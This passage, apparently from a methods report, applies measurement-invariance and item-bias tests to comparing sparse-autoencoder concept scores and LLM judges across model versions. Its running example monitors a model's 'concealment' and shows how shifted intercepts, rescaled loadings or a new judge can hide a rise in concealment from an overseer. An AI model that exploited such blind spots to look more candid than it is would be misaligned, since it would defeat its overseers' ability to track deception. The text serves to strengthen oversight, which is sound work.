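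The test can't show which concepts changed. The same data also fit loadings of 5, 5, 1 and 1 in version B, with an average concealment of 0.08 and a variance of 0.0004. On this reading, the last two concepts work as before and the first two have become five times as sensitive. Concealment has then fallen by almost three quarters, rather than risen by a third as in the original reading. Either pair of unchanged concepts would be enough for partial invariance.

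This ambiguity is general. Klößner and Klopp (2017), in *Metric Measurement Invariance of Latent Variables*, constructed an example with six items and three groups. The items with equal loadings across groups were the first alone, the second to fourth, the last two, or none, depending on the unit chosen for the construct in each group. All four descriptions implied the same data. Analysts can find sets of items whose loadings stay in the same proportions across groups, but they need theory or earlier evidence to decide which set, if any, has kept the same loadings.

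### A change that no test of loadings can detect

Suppose that all four loadings fall to 0.6. The average score is again 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.24, but the metric test now passes. Every covariance between concepts shrinks to 0.36 of its old value, and a model with all four loadings still at 1 fits this perfectly if the variance of concealment shrinks by the same factor and its average is 0.24. Testing the intercepts wouldn't help, since they are zero in both versions. The overseer would conclude that the scores are comparable and that concealment has fallen by a fifth, when it has risen by a third.

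Klößner and Klopp simulated this problem with two groups of 500 respondents and six items, setting each loading in the second group to 4/7 of its value in the first. A test at the 5% level rejected equal loadings in 57 of 1,000 samples, compared with 55 when the loadings were equal. More respondents would not have made the difference detectable, because the two cases imply the same distribution of scores.

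The error carried over into later tests. When the construct's variance was the same in both groups, the researchers wrongly found a difference in variance in all 942 samples that had passed the metric test. When the variance was three times as large in the second group, they found a difference in only 44 of 946. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Student Notebook*, researchers who establish metric invariance can assume that differences in variance don't come from the properties of the scale. That is true if the loadings are equal, but passing the test shows only that they are proportional.

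An overseer cannot test whether a single concept, such as "false reassurance", has kept its loading, as Klopp and Klößner (2023) proved in *Scaling Metric Measurement Invariance Models*. A model that holds one loading per construct equal across the two groups always fits exactly as well as a model that holds none equal, because the constraint only sets the construct's unit in the second group.

Setting the unit separately in each group adds a hidden assumption, so it only appears to make such a test possible. For example, fixing the variance of concealment at 1 in both versions assumes that concealment varies equally in both. In one of Klopp and Klößner's examples, the model's misfit was 0.0194 whichever method they used to set the unit in only one group. When they set the unit in both groups, the misfit ranged from 0.0195 to 0.0356, depending on the method.

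### Why the scale of an SAE feature is partly arbitrary

A uniform change in loadings may sound contrived, but SAE scores have no natural unit. Take a feature with encoder weights *w*, offset *b* and direction *d*. For any positive number *c*,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,w \cdot h + c\,b)\,\frac{d}{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b)\,d.$$

Multiplying a feature's encoder weights and offset by 5 and dividing its direction by 5 makes its score and loading five times as large but leaves its contribution to the reconstruction unchanged.

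Fixing every direction at length 1 removes this freedom, because the score is then the length of the feature's contribution. But activations can still change scale between versions, and developers may divide them by their typical size before training an SAE. If version B's activations are typically 5/3 as large as version A's, this division gives a contribution of the same absolute length only 0.6 times the score in version B. The metric test can't detect this change because it scales every feature's score by the same factor.

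Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, normalised activations before training and converted the scores back into the model's own units. An overseer could do the same, but the converted scores would be misleading if version B's activations were simply larger throughout and its later layers compensated.

Dividing each concept's scores by their standard deviation in each version can create a difference in loadings where none existed. Suppose a concept has a loading of 1 on concealment, and the variances of concealment and of the error are both 1 in version A. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the rescaled loading is 0.71. If the variance of concealment falls to 0.25 in version B, the standard deviation falls to 1.12 and the rescaled loading rises by about a quarter, to 0.89, even though the concept is no more sensitive to concealment than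 before.

### Removing a feature and its match

A loading describes how strongly concealment affects a score. An overseer may also want to know how strongly a feature affects the model's output, and whether its counterpart in a new dictionary has the same effect. In November 2026, Karl Li tested this in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, using SAEs that differed only in their random seed. The models were DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision encoders that produce a list of numbers for each small patch of an image. Their weights stayed fixed.

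Li removed a feature by subtracting its contribution from the activations at one layer, then ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the output, *δ*. Removing the feature's match in another SAE, found by one-to-one cosine matching, gave a second change, *δ′*. The output error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2},$$

summed over 500 images that played no part in training the SAEs. A pair passed this output test if the error was at most 0.25, meaning that the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first. For example, a second change in the same direction as the first but half as large would just pass.

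Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each SAE, and paired every sampled feature with its match in each of the other four.

| Model and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Features that passed in all four other SAEs, of 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 50 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 |

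The SAEs with the lowest pass rate averaged 552 active features per patch, compared with 76 for those with the highest. This fits the evidence that allowing more active features makes a dictionary harder to reproduce, but the layer and dictionary size also differed, so the cause is uncertain. Changing the limit of 0.25 affects the top pass rate only modestly. Tightening it to 0.1 lowers the rate from 70% to 61%, and loosening it to 0.5 raises it to 75%.

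The controls make it very unlikely that many pairs passed by chance. When Li replaced the second SAE with one whose directions stayed random during training, none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. With SAEs trained on random numbers that had the same covariances as real activations, 1 of 5,120 pairs passed in the two settings tested. When Li gave each feature another feature's match, none of the 4,608 attempts passed.

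Two further checks used altered copies of the SAEs. Every pair still passed after the features were rescaled by factors of up to about 7, as the algebra predicts. Shuffling the encoder weights among the features while keeping their decoder directions made every pair fail, even though each matched pair had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, because two features with the same direction can still be active on different parts of an image.

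Splitting explains few of the failures. Li also replaced each feature with a weighted sum of all the features in the second SAE, fitted to reproduce the original contribution. In the setting with the highest pass rate, this raised the number of passes only from 1,790 to 1,852. It is unknown whether the features that passed also kept their meaning. Li tried to name features after the objects they responded to, but more than nine in ten matched no object category well enough to get a name.

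### How similar two features have to be

Running the later layers for every pair is slow, so Li also compared the two contributions at the layer where the SAEs operate. This comparison depends on three numbers. The decoder cosine is *c*. The cosine between the two features' scores over all the inputs is *ρ*, which equals 1 if one set of scores is a constant multiple of the other. The ratio of the second feature's scores to the first's, measured by their root mean squares, is *r*. Since both directions have length 1, the layer error is

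$$\frac{\sum \lVert z'd' - zd \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert zd \rVert^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Li predicted that a pair would pass the output test whenever its layer error was at most 0.25. This rule was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Completing the square shows how demanding it is:

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho = (r - c\rho)^2 + 1 - (c\rho)^2.$$

The squared term can't be negative, so the layer error is at least 1 − (*cρ*)², the value it takes when *r* = *cρ*. An error of 0.25 or less therefore requires *cρ* to be at least √0.75, or 0.866. Since neither cosine can exceed 1, each must be at least 0.866. A pair at the common matching threshold of 0.7 has a layer error of at least 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, even if its scores are perfectly proportional, so it can't pass this rule.

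Recurrence rates based on a threshold of 0.7 can therefore include many features that are not interchangeable. A pair that fails the layer rule could still pass the output test if the difference between the two contributions did not affect the later layers' output, but this seems uncommon for pairs near 0.7. When Li fitted cosine thresholds to predict the output test in a separate setting, the best threshold for the decoder was 0.96. A pair can also pass the layer rule but fail the output test. One pair had a layer error of only 0.178 but an output error of 0.451 on a fresh set of images.

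The layer rule constrains direction more tightly than scale. If *c* and *ρ* are both 1, the error is (1 − *r*)², so any ratio from 0.5 to 1.5 passes. Within a single model with intercepts of zero, a concept whose loading fell to 0.2 would fail, with an error of 0.64, but one whose loading fell to 0.6 would pass, with an error of 0.16. A fall to 0.6 in all four concepts is enough to turn a rise in concealment into a reported decline, so an overseer who uses this comparison to check loadings should look at *r* itself.

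Applying the method to two versions of a language model would be harder. Within one model, both features respond to the same level of the construct, so *r* reflects only the change of dictionary, but between versions *r* would also rise if version B concealed more. The layer error subtracts one contribution from the other, which makes little sense if the update has rotated the activations. The output test would be easier to adapt because both versions assign probabilities to the same possible next words, but a failure could come from the new weights or the new vocabulary.

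### Comparing how much concepts influence a model

Overseers may care more about a concept's influence than its average score, and the most influential features can be the hardest to reproduce. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked the features of ten language models by how much deleting each one worsened next-word prediction. In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in an SAE trained from another seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

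In these five models, more than 90% of the variation in the activations lay along a single direction. Each SAE divided this direction among dozens of features in a different way. The parts of those features that pointed in other directions largely cancelled out, so deleting one feature left the others' parts uncancelled and made the deleted feature look important. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. Without such a correction, an overseer who listed the most influential concepts in each version could see almost all of them change even if the model had not changed.

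Influence between concepts is even harder to compare because it depends on the units of two features. Researchers describe this influence with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each later-layer feature's score changes per unit of each earlier-layer feature. Doubling the scale of the earlier feature halves the estimate, and doubling the scale of the later feature doubles it.

Li measured how much of such a graph carries over between SAEs trained from different seeds on two neighbouring layers of Pythia 70M. Matching features one to one scored 0.22 on a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction of the first graph and 0 is no better than a graph of zeros. Sparse maps, which write each feature of the first SAE as a combination of a few features of the second, scored 0.57. A single feature was enough to fit only a fifth of the directions.

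Even when the model is the same, pairing concepts one by one loses most of the information about how they influence each other. An overseer might find that "withholding information" has much less influence on "apology" than before because the influence now runs through three features, only one of which has the expected label. Combining features helped far more here than in the vision study, but the measures differ. The vision study counted features that passed a fixed threshold, whereas the graph score also reflects partial improvements.

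The usual practice of including only active features causes further losses. Li's SAEs keep at most the 32 highest-scoring features for each token and set the rest to zero. On the part of the first graph that involves only active features, the sparse maps scored 0.85 when they could use every feature of the second SAE, but 0.47 when they could use only its active features. Most of this loss came from excluding features just below the cutoff. Restoring the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random 10% recovered 11%.

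A concept's influence may therefore seem to vanish because its feature ranked 33rd instead of 32nd. Keeping the scores from before the cutoff would avoid this, but more accurate feature scores don't necessarily give a better account of the model's behaviour. Li also built a graph that recomputes which features are active after a deletion. On a public pair of SAEs, this cut the median relative error in the predicted feature scores from 0.739 to 0.121. But when Li wrote the predicted scores back into the model, they were worse at predicting how the deletion would change the model's choice between singular and plural verbs, with an average error of 0.285, against 0.146 for the ordinary graph. An overseer who wants to know whether a concept affects a model's answers should measure the change in the answers directly.

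## Scalar invariance: whether equal scores mean equal levels

Even with equal loadings, the two versions' scores may start from different places. Scalar invariance therefore also requires

$$\nu^A_j = \nu^B_j$$

for every concept *j*. Two responses that conceal equally then have the same expected score, whichever version produced them. The difference between the versions' average scores shows why this matters:

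$$\mu^B_j - \mu^A_j = (\nu^B_j - \nu^A_j) + \lambda_j(\alpha_B - \alpha_A).$$

Only the last term concerns concealment, and it is the whole difference only if the intercepts are equal.

A statement like "concealment fell by a fifth" requires more than equal intercepts, because they cancel out of a difference but not out of a ratio. Suppose the loadings are all 1 and the intercepts average 0.10 in both versions. Scores of 0.30 and 0.24 then correspond to concealment of 0.20 and 0.14, a fall of 30%. If the intercepts average 0.20, the same scores correspond to concealment of 0.10 and 0.04, a fall of 60%. The fall is a fifth only if the intercepts average zero and zero on the construct means no concealment at all. An overseer who can't justify that zero point could instead express the fall in standard deviations of version A's concealment, which doesn't depend on where zero is.

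### A lower score with no change in concealment

Suppose concealment averages 0.30 in both versions, every loading is 1, and every intercept in version A is zero. In version B, "withholding information" has an intercept of −0.24, perhaps because its new feature activates only on stronger evidence. Its average score therefore drops from 0.30 to 0.06. The other three concepts stay at 0.30, so the overall mean is (0.06 + 3 × 0.30)/4 = 0.24, and the overseer reports that concealment has fallen by a fifth.

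The report would be the same if all four intercepts dropped by 0.06, or if the intercepts stayed at zero and concealment really fell to 0.24.

| | Version A | B: one intercept 0.24 lower | B: every intercept 0.06 lower | B: less concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding information | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| False reassurance | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Avoiding suspicion | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
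| Covering tracks | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Mean score | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Actual concealment | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

A test of scalar invariance can detect the single lower intercept. With every loading at 1, a change in concealment moves all four averages by the same amount. Here one moved by 0.24 and the others didn't move, so a model with equal intercepts can't reproduce the pattern. But the scores in the last two columns are identical. Their variances and covariances also match, because subtracting a constant from a score changes neither. Any test that uses only the scores must therefore give the same result for both columns.

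### A shift that concept scores cannot reveal

The general rule is simple. Take any number *c*, raise version B's average concealment by *c*, and lower each intercept by *λ<sub>j</sub>c*. The average scores stay where they were:

$$(\nu_j - \lambda_j c) + \lambda_j(\alpha + c) = \nu_j + \lambda_j\alpha.$$

With *c* = 0.06, this turns the real fall in the last column into the uniform drop in intercepts beside it. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, derive the same rule for yes-or-no items, where the change does not affect the probability of any pattern of answers. According to *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021), which assumes equal loadings in the two groups, this ambiguity remains even with unlimited respondents, but it is the only one that remains when there are three or more items.

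A shift therefore goes undetected only if it is proportional to the loadings. If the four loadings were 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, drops of 0.06, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03 would go undetected, but an equal drop of 0.06 in every concept would make the model fit worse.

Changes in one concept relative to another can also still be detected. In the single-intercept example, "withholding information" differs from each of the other concepts by 0.24, and no choice of *c* removes that gap. As Wallin and Huang point out, such a gap shows that two items no longer behave alike but not which of them changed. The same scores would arise if "withholding information" had kept its intercept, the other three had risen by 0.24, and concealment had fallen from 0.30 to 0.06. A change in one concept is a simpler explanation than a change in three, but preferring it requires an assumption about how vocabularies change. Methods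 for locating item bias have to make some assumption of this kind.

Health researchers face the same problem when patients fill in one questionnaire before and after treatment. Verdam, Oort and Sprangers (2021), in *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift*, give the example of cancer patients who get used to nausea and so report less of it at the same level of physical health. They call this recalibration and look for it as a change in an item's intercept. *Response shift after coronary revascularization* found recalibration in vitality, whose intercept was 0.14 standard deviations lower at follow-up. The analysis could detect this because vitality moved relative to the other items. If patients had recalibrated all their answers in proportion to the items' loadings, the result would have looked like a change in their health.

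When an overseer's scores pass the scalar test, either the intercepts are equal or they have all shifted together. Four unrelated shifts would seldom produce this pattern, so the overseer should mainly worry about causes that affect every concept at once. Ruling out a shared shift takes outside information, such as texts whose level of concealment is already known.

### What moves an intercept

An SAE adds an offset to each feature before the ReLU, and this offset sets the feature's activation threshold. Lowering the offset by 0.24 lowers the score by 0.24 on every input where the feature is still active. If every response has a concealment level above 0.24, only the intercept changes. But if concealment is normally distributed with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, about 27% of responses fall below the new threshold and score zero instead of a negative number. The average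 score is then 0.077 rather than 0.06, and the slope of the best-fitting line drops to 0.73, so part of the change appears in the loading.

The penalty on activity can lower every concept's score together. Take an input with one active feature, whose direction has length 1 and whose true strength is *a*. If *β* is the weight of the penalty, the SAE's loss on this input is

$$(a - z)^2 + \beta z,$$

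which is smallest at *z* = *a* − *β*/2. An SAE trained this way tends to understate each active feature by half the penalty weight. A developer who raised *β* by 0.12 when training version B's dictionary would lower every concept's score by 0.06, which is exactly the shift that the test can't detect when the loadings are equal. The result is exact only if the active features' directions are at right angles. Still, a developer might well adjust *β* for a new model just to keep the number of active features steady.

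Other SAEs fix that number directly, and a tighter limit mostly removes weak activations. Suppose half the responses have a concealment level of 0.10 and half have a level of 0.50, and a concept's score equals that level. If a tighter limit sets the weak scores to zero, the average score falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The slope of the line relating score to concealment rises from 1 to 1.25, and its intercept falls from 0 to −0.125. The metric test might also fail here, which would at least warn the overseer.

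Labels are different because a new label can lead the overseer to a feature with a different baseline level. When a language model scores concepts from written definitions, the wording can change the scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 11 models mark 125 essays, once on five separate criteria and once with a single overall mark. The change of format moved the average by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the model.

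### Replacing the model that does the scoring

The effect of a new scoring model is easier to measure than the effect of a new dictionary, because researchers can give the same texts to the old scorer and the new one. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, did this for judges, which are language models that grade the work of people or other models. Three pairs of open-weight judges, each an older and a newer model from the same family, scored the same 348 machine-learning research proposals with the same instructions. The proposals were derived from conference submissions and came with human reviewers' scores. Zhang and Yang registered their main analyses before generating the scores and collected 14,882 judge responses.

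They tested every pair on 48 selected proposals, some known to be sound or flawed, and then on a wider pool of 220 (300 for Mistral). The shifts below are in standard deviations of the scores.

| Change of judge | Shift on selected proposals | Shift on wider pool | Top 30% that changed | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 26% |
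| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

The Qwen result is the closest to a plain shift in intercepts. The proposals' average score rose by about a third of a standard deviation even though the proposals hadn't changed. If a judge's concealment scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 across responses, a shift of 0.3 standard deviations would move their average by 0.06, enough to account for the overseer's entire fall from 0.30 to 0.24.

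The gap may exist because the newer judges knew more about the subject. Zhang and Yang tested this on the Qwen and Gemma pairs by giving both judges in a pair the same factual summary of each proposal. The gap barely narrowed, and the results rule out a reduction of 0.14 standard deviations or more. Irrelevant facts in the same format narrowed it at least as much, so the small effect probably came from the format. However, the summaries contained few of the facts that reviewers had identified as weaknesses, so better evidence might have narrowed the gap more.

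Gemma's average shift is small, but it combines larger shifts in opposite directions. The newer judge was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the proposals that human reviewers rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on those they rated highest. An overseer who looked only at the wider pool's average might conclude that little had changed.

With Mistral, the average matters little because the newer judge gave 93% of the pool the same score. The gap between sound and flawed proposals fell from 0.73 to 0.24 standard deviations. The newer judge's written comments remained specific to each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it still found more in the flawed ones. The problem was in converting an assessment into a score. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning raised the standard deviation of its scores from 0.31 to 0.53, still below the older judge's 0.94 with the original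 wording.

The 59% turnover in Mistral's top 30% overstates the effect of the new version, because the older judge was inconsistent. When it scored the pool a second time, 38% of its top 30% changed. In a comparison that allowed for this noise, the new version added about 14 percentage points of turnover for Mistral, compared with 12 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma. By that measure, Gemma's ranking changed the most, although its average score changed the least.

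Newer judges were not consistently stricter. In two further pairs, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the selected proposals and 0.73 on the wider pool, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its smaller V4 Flash. The shifts also depended on the task. On 48 pieces of code, the Qwen pair showed no clear shift, and the newer Mistral judge was much more lenient but no longer gave nearly everything the same score. A correction based on coding tasks might therefore be wrong for conversations.

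Sunkavalli found similar shifts in essay marking. Twelve models marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All five version changes moved the average score, by between 19 and 133 points. The largest shift was from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, so a school that re-marked the same essays after that update would see the average fall by 133 points. Some of the shift could have come from the hosted platform the models ran on rather than the weights, but the school would see the same decline either way.

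The usual check on a judge, its correlation with human ratings, would miss most of these differences in level. All twelve models' marks correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, although their averages differed by up to 219 points. Correlation ignores a constant difference, so a developer who validates a new scorer this way learns nothing about its intercept.

### Origin, order and resolution

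Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score for a text *x* as

$$s(x) = g(w \cdot z(x) + b),$$

where *z(x)* lists the judge's assessments on criteria such as soundness and novelty, *w* holds the weight of each criterion, *b* is an offset, and *g* is an increasing function that turns the result into a score. A new judge can change the origin of the scale (*b*), the order of the texts (*w*) or the resolution of the scores (*g*). These three failures resemble changes in intercepts, changes in loadings and a loss of discrimination, though none of the parallels is exact.

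A change of origin is the closest match and the change most likely to produce a hidden shift, since a single judge may score all four concealment concepts. If its replacement is more lenient about everything, all four intercepts fall together, and the scalar test may well pass. The match is only approximate because *b* is inside *g*. If *g* is curved, the same change in *b* moves some scores more than others. Even for Qwen, a straight-line conversion from old scores to new ones removed less than 8% of the variation in the gap between individual proposals. Much of that variation was noise, though, because the gaps for single proposals were not very repeatable.

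A change in the order of responses corresponds less well to a change in loading. With a single construct and a positive loading, changing the size of the loading stretches or compresses the scores but never reverses the expected order of two responses. A reversal requires at least two underlying properties. A judge might have counted omissions as the main sign of concealment and now give more weight to vague answers. In psychometric terms, the score has loadings on two constructs, and their ratio has changed. Converting the old scores cannot fix this, because two responses with the same old score may deserve different new ones, so the responses have to be scored again.

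A loss of resolution is like a loading close to zero. The invariance tests may not catch it, since the metric test misses any change that scales every loading equally. A simpler check is to count how often the scorer gives its most common value. Zhang and Yang suggest not using a new judge that gives more than half the texts the same score or barely separates sound texts from flawed ones. The one-half limit suits overall grades better than SAE features, which are inactive on most inputs even when they work properly.

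The study did not estimate loadings or intercepts, because each proposal received one overall score and a factor model needs several indicators. The texts were also fixed, which made the judges' effect easy to isolate. However, an overseer comparing two versions of a model usually has new responses as well as a new scorer.

### Averages of yes-or-no scores

Scalar invariance is enough to compare average scores when the scores are continuous and follow the straight-line model. Many concept scores don't meet these conditions, including a judge's yes-or-no answers and the share of responses on which a feature is active. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) show in *Does strict invariance matter?* that comparing the averages of such scores requires strict invariance, which adds the condition that error variances are equal.

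This happens because noise pushes some responses over the threshold. Suppose a concept counts as active when its underlying score exceeds 1. In both versions the underlying score averages 0, and concealment contributes a variance of 1. If the error variance is also 1, the concept is active on 24% of responses. If the error variance rises to 2.25 in version B, the concept is active on 29%, even though concealment, the loading, the intercept and the threshold are unchanged. For a concept that is active on more than half of responses, extra noise lowers the share.

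Tse and colleagues simulated questionnaires for two groups with the same average level of the construct. In the worst cases, three of the ten items had 2.25 times as much error variance in one group as in the other. The groups' average scores then differed significantly at the 5% level in 18% of samples for yes-or-no items and nearly 20% for items with seven answer categories. This false-positive rate rose with sample size, and the largest groups had only 500 people. An overseer with many thousands of inputs could expect false differences far more often.

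The same reasoning applies to SAE scores, even though they are continuous above zero. If the input to the ReLU is normally distributed around zero, the average score is 0.40 times the input's standard deviation. If a new, less noisy feature reduces that standard deviation from 0.75 to 0.60, the average score falls from 0.30 to 0.24, and the model would look more candid because the feature improved.

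Analysts can avoid some of this by estimating the construct's average level from a fitted model instead of averaging the scores. Tse and colleagues found that scalar invariance is then enough for items with three or more ordered categories. Partial scalar invariance is also enough if the model correctly allows for the items that differ. Yes-or-no items contain less information, so at least some of them must still have equal error variances. An overseer who asks a judge to rate concealment on a five-point scale therefore has fewer conditions to meet than one who asks for a yes or a no.

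### Comparing two single responses

An overseer may also want to compare individual cases, for example to decide which of two responses to investigate. Scalar invariance guarantees that responses with equal concealment have equal expected scores. The overseer needs the reverse, that responses with equal scores have equal expected concealment, and Sočan proves that scalar invariance doesn't guarantee this.

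Suppose the intercepts are all zero and the loadings all 1. For a response with a mean score of *m* across the four concepts, Sočan's formula for its expected concealment becomes

$$E(\eta \mid m) = \omega m + (1 - \omega)\alpha,$$

where *α* is the version's average concealment and *ω* is the share of the variance in mean scores that comes from concealment rather than error. This is regression to the mean again: the less reliable the score, the more the estimate moves towards the version's average.

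Suppose one response from each version scores 0.50. Version A averages 0.30, version B averages 0.24, and *ω* is 0.8 in both. The expected concealment is 0.460 for version A's response and 0.448 for version B's, a difference small enough to ignore. If version B's scores are noisier, with an *ω* of 0.6, the expected concealment of its response drops to 0.396. An overseer who treats the two responses as equally serious would then overestimate how serious version B's is.

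Equal scores therefore have the same meaning for individual responses only if the versions also have equal averages and equal values of *ω*. Strict invariance would not be enough, since the averages could still differ. This requirement is awkward for oversight because the overseer is often looking for a change in the average.

The error is often small. Sočan re-analysed a resilience questionnaire for two groups with different levels of education, whose averages differed by 0.34 standard deviations, with *ω* values of 0.79 and 0.84. The error exceeded 0.2 standard deviations only for people who scored 12 or less out of 40. The error shrinks to zero as *ω* approaches 1, so an overseer can reduce it by measuring concealment with more concepts. If concealment and each concept's error both have a variance of 0.01, four concepts give an *ω* of 0.80 and eight give 0.89. With eight concepts in both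 versions, the difference in expected concealment between the two responses would shrink from 0.012 to 0.007.

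## Item bias: finding the concepts that behave differently

When two vocabularies fail the metric or scalar test, an overseer needs to know which concepts caused the failure. Psychometricians check items one at a time for differential item functioning (DIF), also known as item bias. An item shows DIF if respondents from two groups score differently on it even though they have the same level of the construct. For a concept that is either active or inactive, this means that

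$$P(\text{active} \mid \eta, A) \neq P(\text{active} \mid \eta, B)$$

at some level *η* of concealment.

Holding *η* fixed separates DIF from a real difference between the versions, which psychometricians call impact. Suppose that in both versions "false reassurance" is active on 20% of the responses that conceal little and 60% of those that conceal a lot. If half of version A's responses conceal a lot, the concept is active on 40% of its responses. If only a fifth of version B's do, the concept is active on 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28%. The whole drop is impact, because the concept works identically in both versions. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) describes the principle as comparing the comparable.

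DIF can be the same size at every level of the construct or vary with it. The difference is easiest to see in log odds, the logarithm of the probability that a concept is active divided by the probability that it isn't. If *g* is 0 for version A and 1 for version B, then

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\eta + \beta_2 g + \beta_3 g\eta.$$

DIF is uniform if only *β*<sub>2</sub> differs from zero, because the gap between the versions is then the same at every level. If *β*<sub>3</sub> also differs from zero, the gap changes with the level and the DIF is non-uniform. For example, a new feature that still detects blatant concealment but misses subtle cases would show non-uniform DIF. *β*<sub>2</sub> corresponds roughly to a changed intercept and *β*<sub>3</sub> to a changed loading.

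### Counting activations at matched levels

The Mantel–Haenszel method needs only counts. The analyst gives every response a matching score, usually the number of concealment concepts active on it, and groups responses from both versions that have the same score. Within each group, the analyst counts how often the concept under study is active in each version. If the concept works the same way in both, the odds that it is active should be about equal for the two versions within every group.

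*Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* (Scott, Fayers and colleagues, 2010) recommends including the suspect concept in the matching score because studies have found that this makes detection more accurate. With only four concepts, including it leaves just three useful groups, since a score of 0 or 4 already determines whether the suspect concept is active.

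Here is an invented example with two groups:

| Matched level | Active in A | Inactive in A | Active in B | Inactive in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| High | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

Call the four counts in a row *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and their total *N*. The common odds ratio is

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\sum ad/N}{\sum bc/N} = \frac{1800/200 + 3600/200}{800/200 + 1600/200} = \frac{27}{12} = 2.25.$$

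At the same matched level, the odds that the concept is active are 2.25 times as high in version A as in version B.

ETS, an American developer of standardised tests, converts this ratio to its delta scale by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35. This gives −2.35 × ln 2.25, or about −1.9, and the minus sign means that the concept is more readily active in version A. According to a course chapter on DIF that Derek Briggs wrote with the AI tool Claude Code, ETS treats values below 1 in size as negligible and values above 1.5 as large.

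The label "large" also requires statistical support. Scott and colleagues describe an adapted rule under which the odds ratio must exceed 1.89 and be significantly greater than 1.53 (1.5 and 1 on the delta scale). The 95% confidence interval in the example runs from about 1.4 to 3.6, so the DIF is clearly not zero but narrowly fails to qualify as large. With twice as many responses in the same proportions, the interval would start at about 1.6 and the DIF would qualify.

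The method can miss non-uniform DIF entirely. If the concept were active on 40 of version A's high-level responses and 60 of version B's, the odds would still differ by a factor of 2.25 at each level, but in opposite directions. The common odds ratio would be 17/22, or 0.77, which is 0.6 on the delta scale and would be classified as negligible.

### Regression and the likelihood-ratio test

Logistic regression can detect both kinds of DIF. For each concept, the analyst fits three models. The first predicts whether the concept is active from the matching score alone, the second adds the model version, and the third also adds the product of score and version. If adding the version improves the fit, the concept shows uniform DIF. If adding the product improves it further, the DIF is non-uniform.

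In the counts above, adding the version improves the fit by a chi-square of 12.0 for one extra parameter, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand. The version's coefficient is −0.81, which is −ln 2.25, and the product's coefficient is zero. In the altered example, the product's coefficient is 1.62, so regression detects what the common odds ratio did not. Regression also lets the analyst adjust for other variables, such as the topic of conversation. Scott and colleagues suggest at least 200 respondents per group, which an overseer who can run thousands of inputs can easily reach.

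Both methods assume that responses with equal matching scores have equal levels of concealment. That is doubtful when the versions differ, because regression to the mean pulls the expected levels towards different averages. Wallin and Huang point out that matching on the total score removes the effect of a real difference between the groups if every item has the same discrimination (the yes-or-no counterpart of a loading) and none shows DIF. Matching doesn't remove that effect when discriminations are unequal, so a real change in concealment can look like DIF in a concept that has none.

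The item-response likelihood-ratio test avoids this by estimating the construct instead of using a matching score. The analyst chooses some concepts as anchors, gives each anchor the same curve in both versions, and sets version A's average to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. Version B's average and standard deviation remain free, so the model can represent a real change. The analyst then fits the model twice, once with the suspect's curve equal in both versions and once with a separate slope and intercept for each. If *ℓ* is the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model gives to the data, the test statistic is

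$$G^2 = 2(\ell_{\text{separate}} - \ell_{\text{equal}}).$$

If *ℓ* rose from −5,210 to −5,204, *G*<sup>2</sup> would be 12, well above the 5% critical value of 5.99 for two extra parameters. Fitting a third model, in which only the intercepts differ, shows whether the slope has changed too. These tests assume that the anchors are free of DIF.

### When both versions process the same inputs

The standard forms of these tests assume that all responses are independent. An overseer who runs the same inputs through versions A and B violates this assumption, because an input that activates a concept in version A will often activate it in version B.

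This can make the tests too cautious. At the high level in the example, the concept is active on 60% of responses in version A and 40% in version B. With 100 separate inputs for each version, this difference of 20 percentage points has a standard error of 6.9 points. If both versions processed the same 100 inputs and their results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be 4.9 points. Families of similar prompts tend to have the opposite effect, making the tests not cautious enough.

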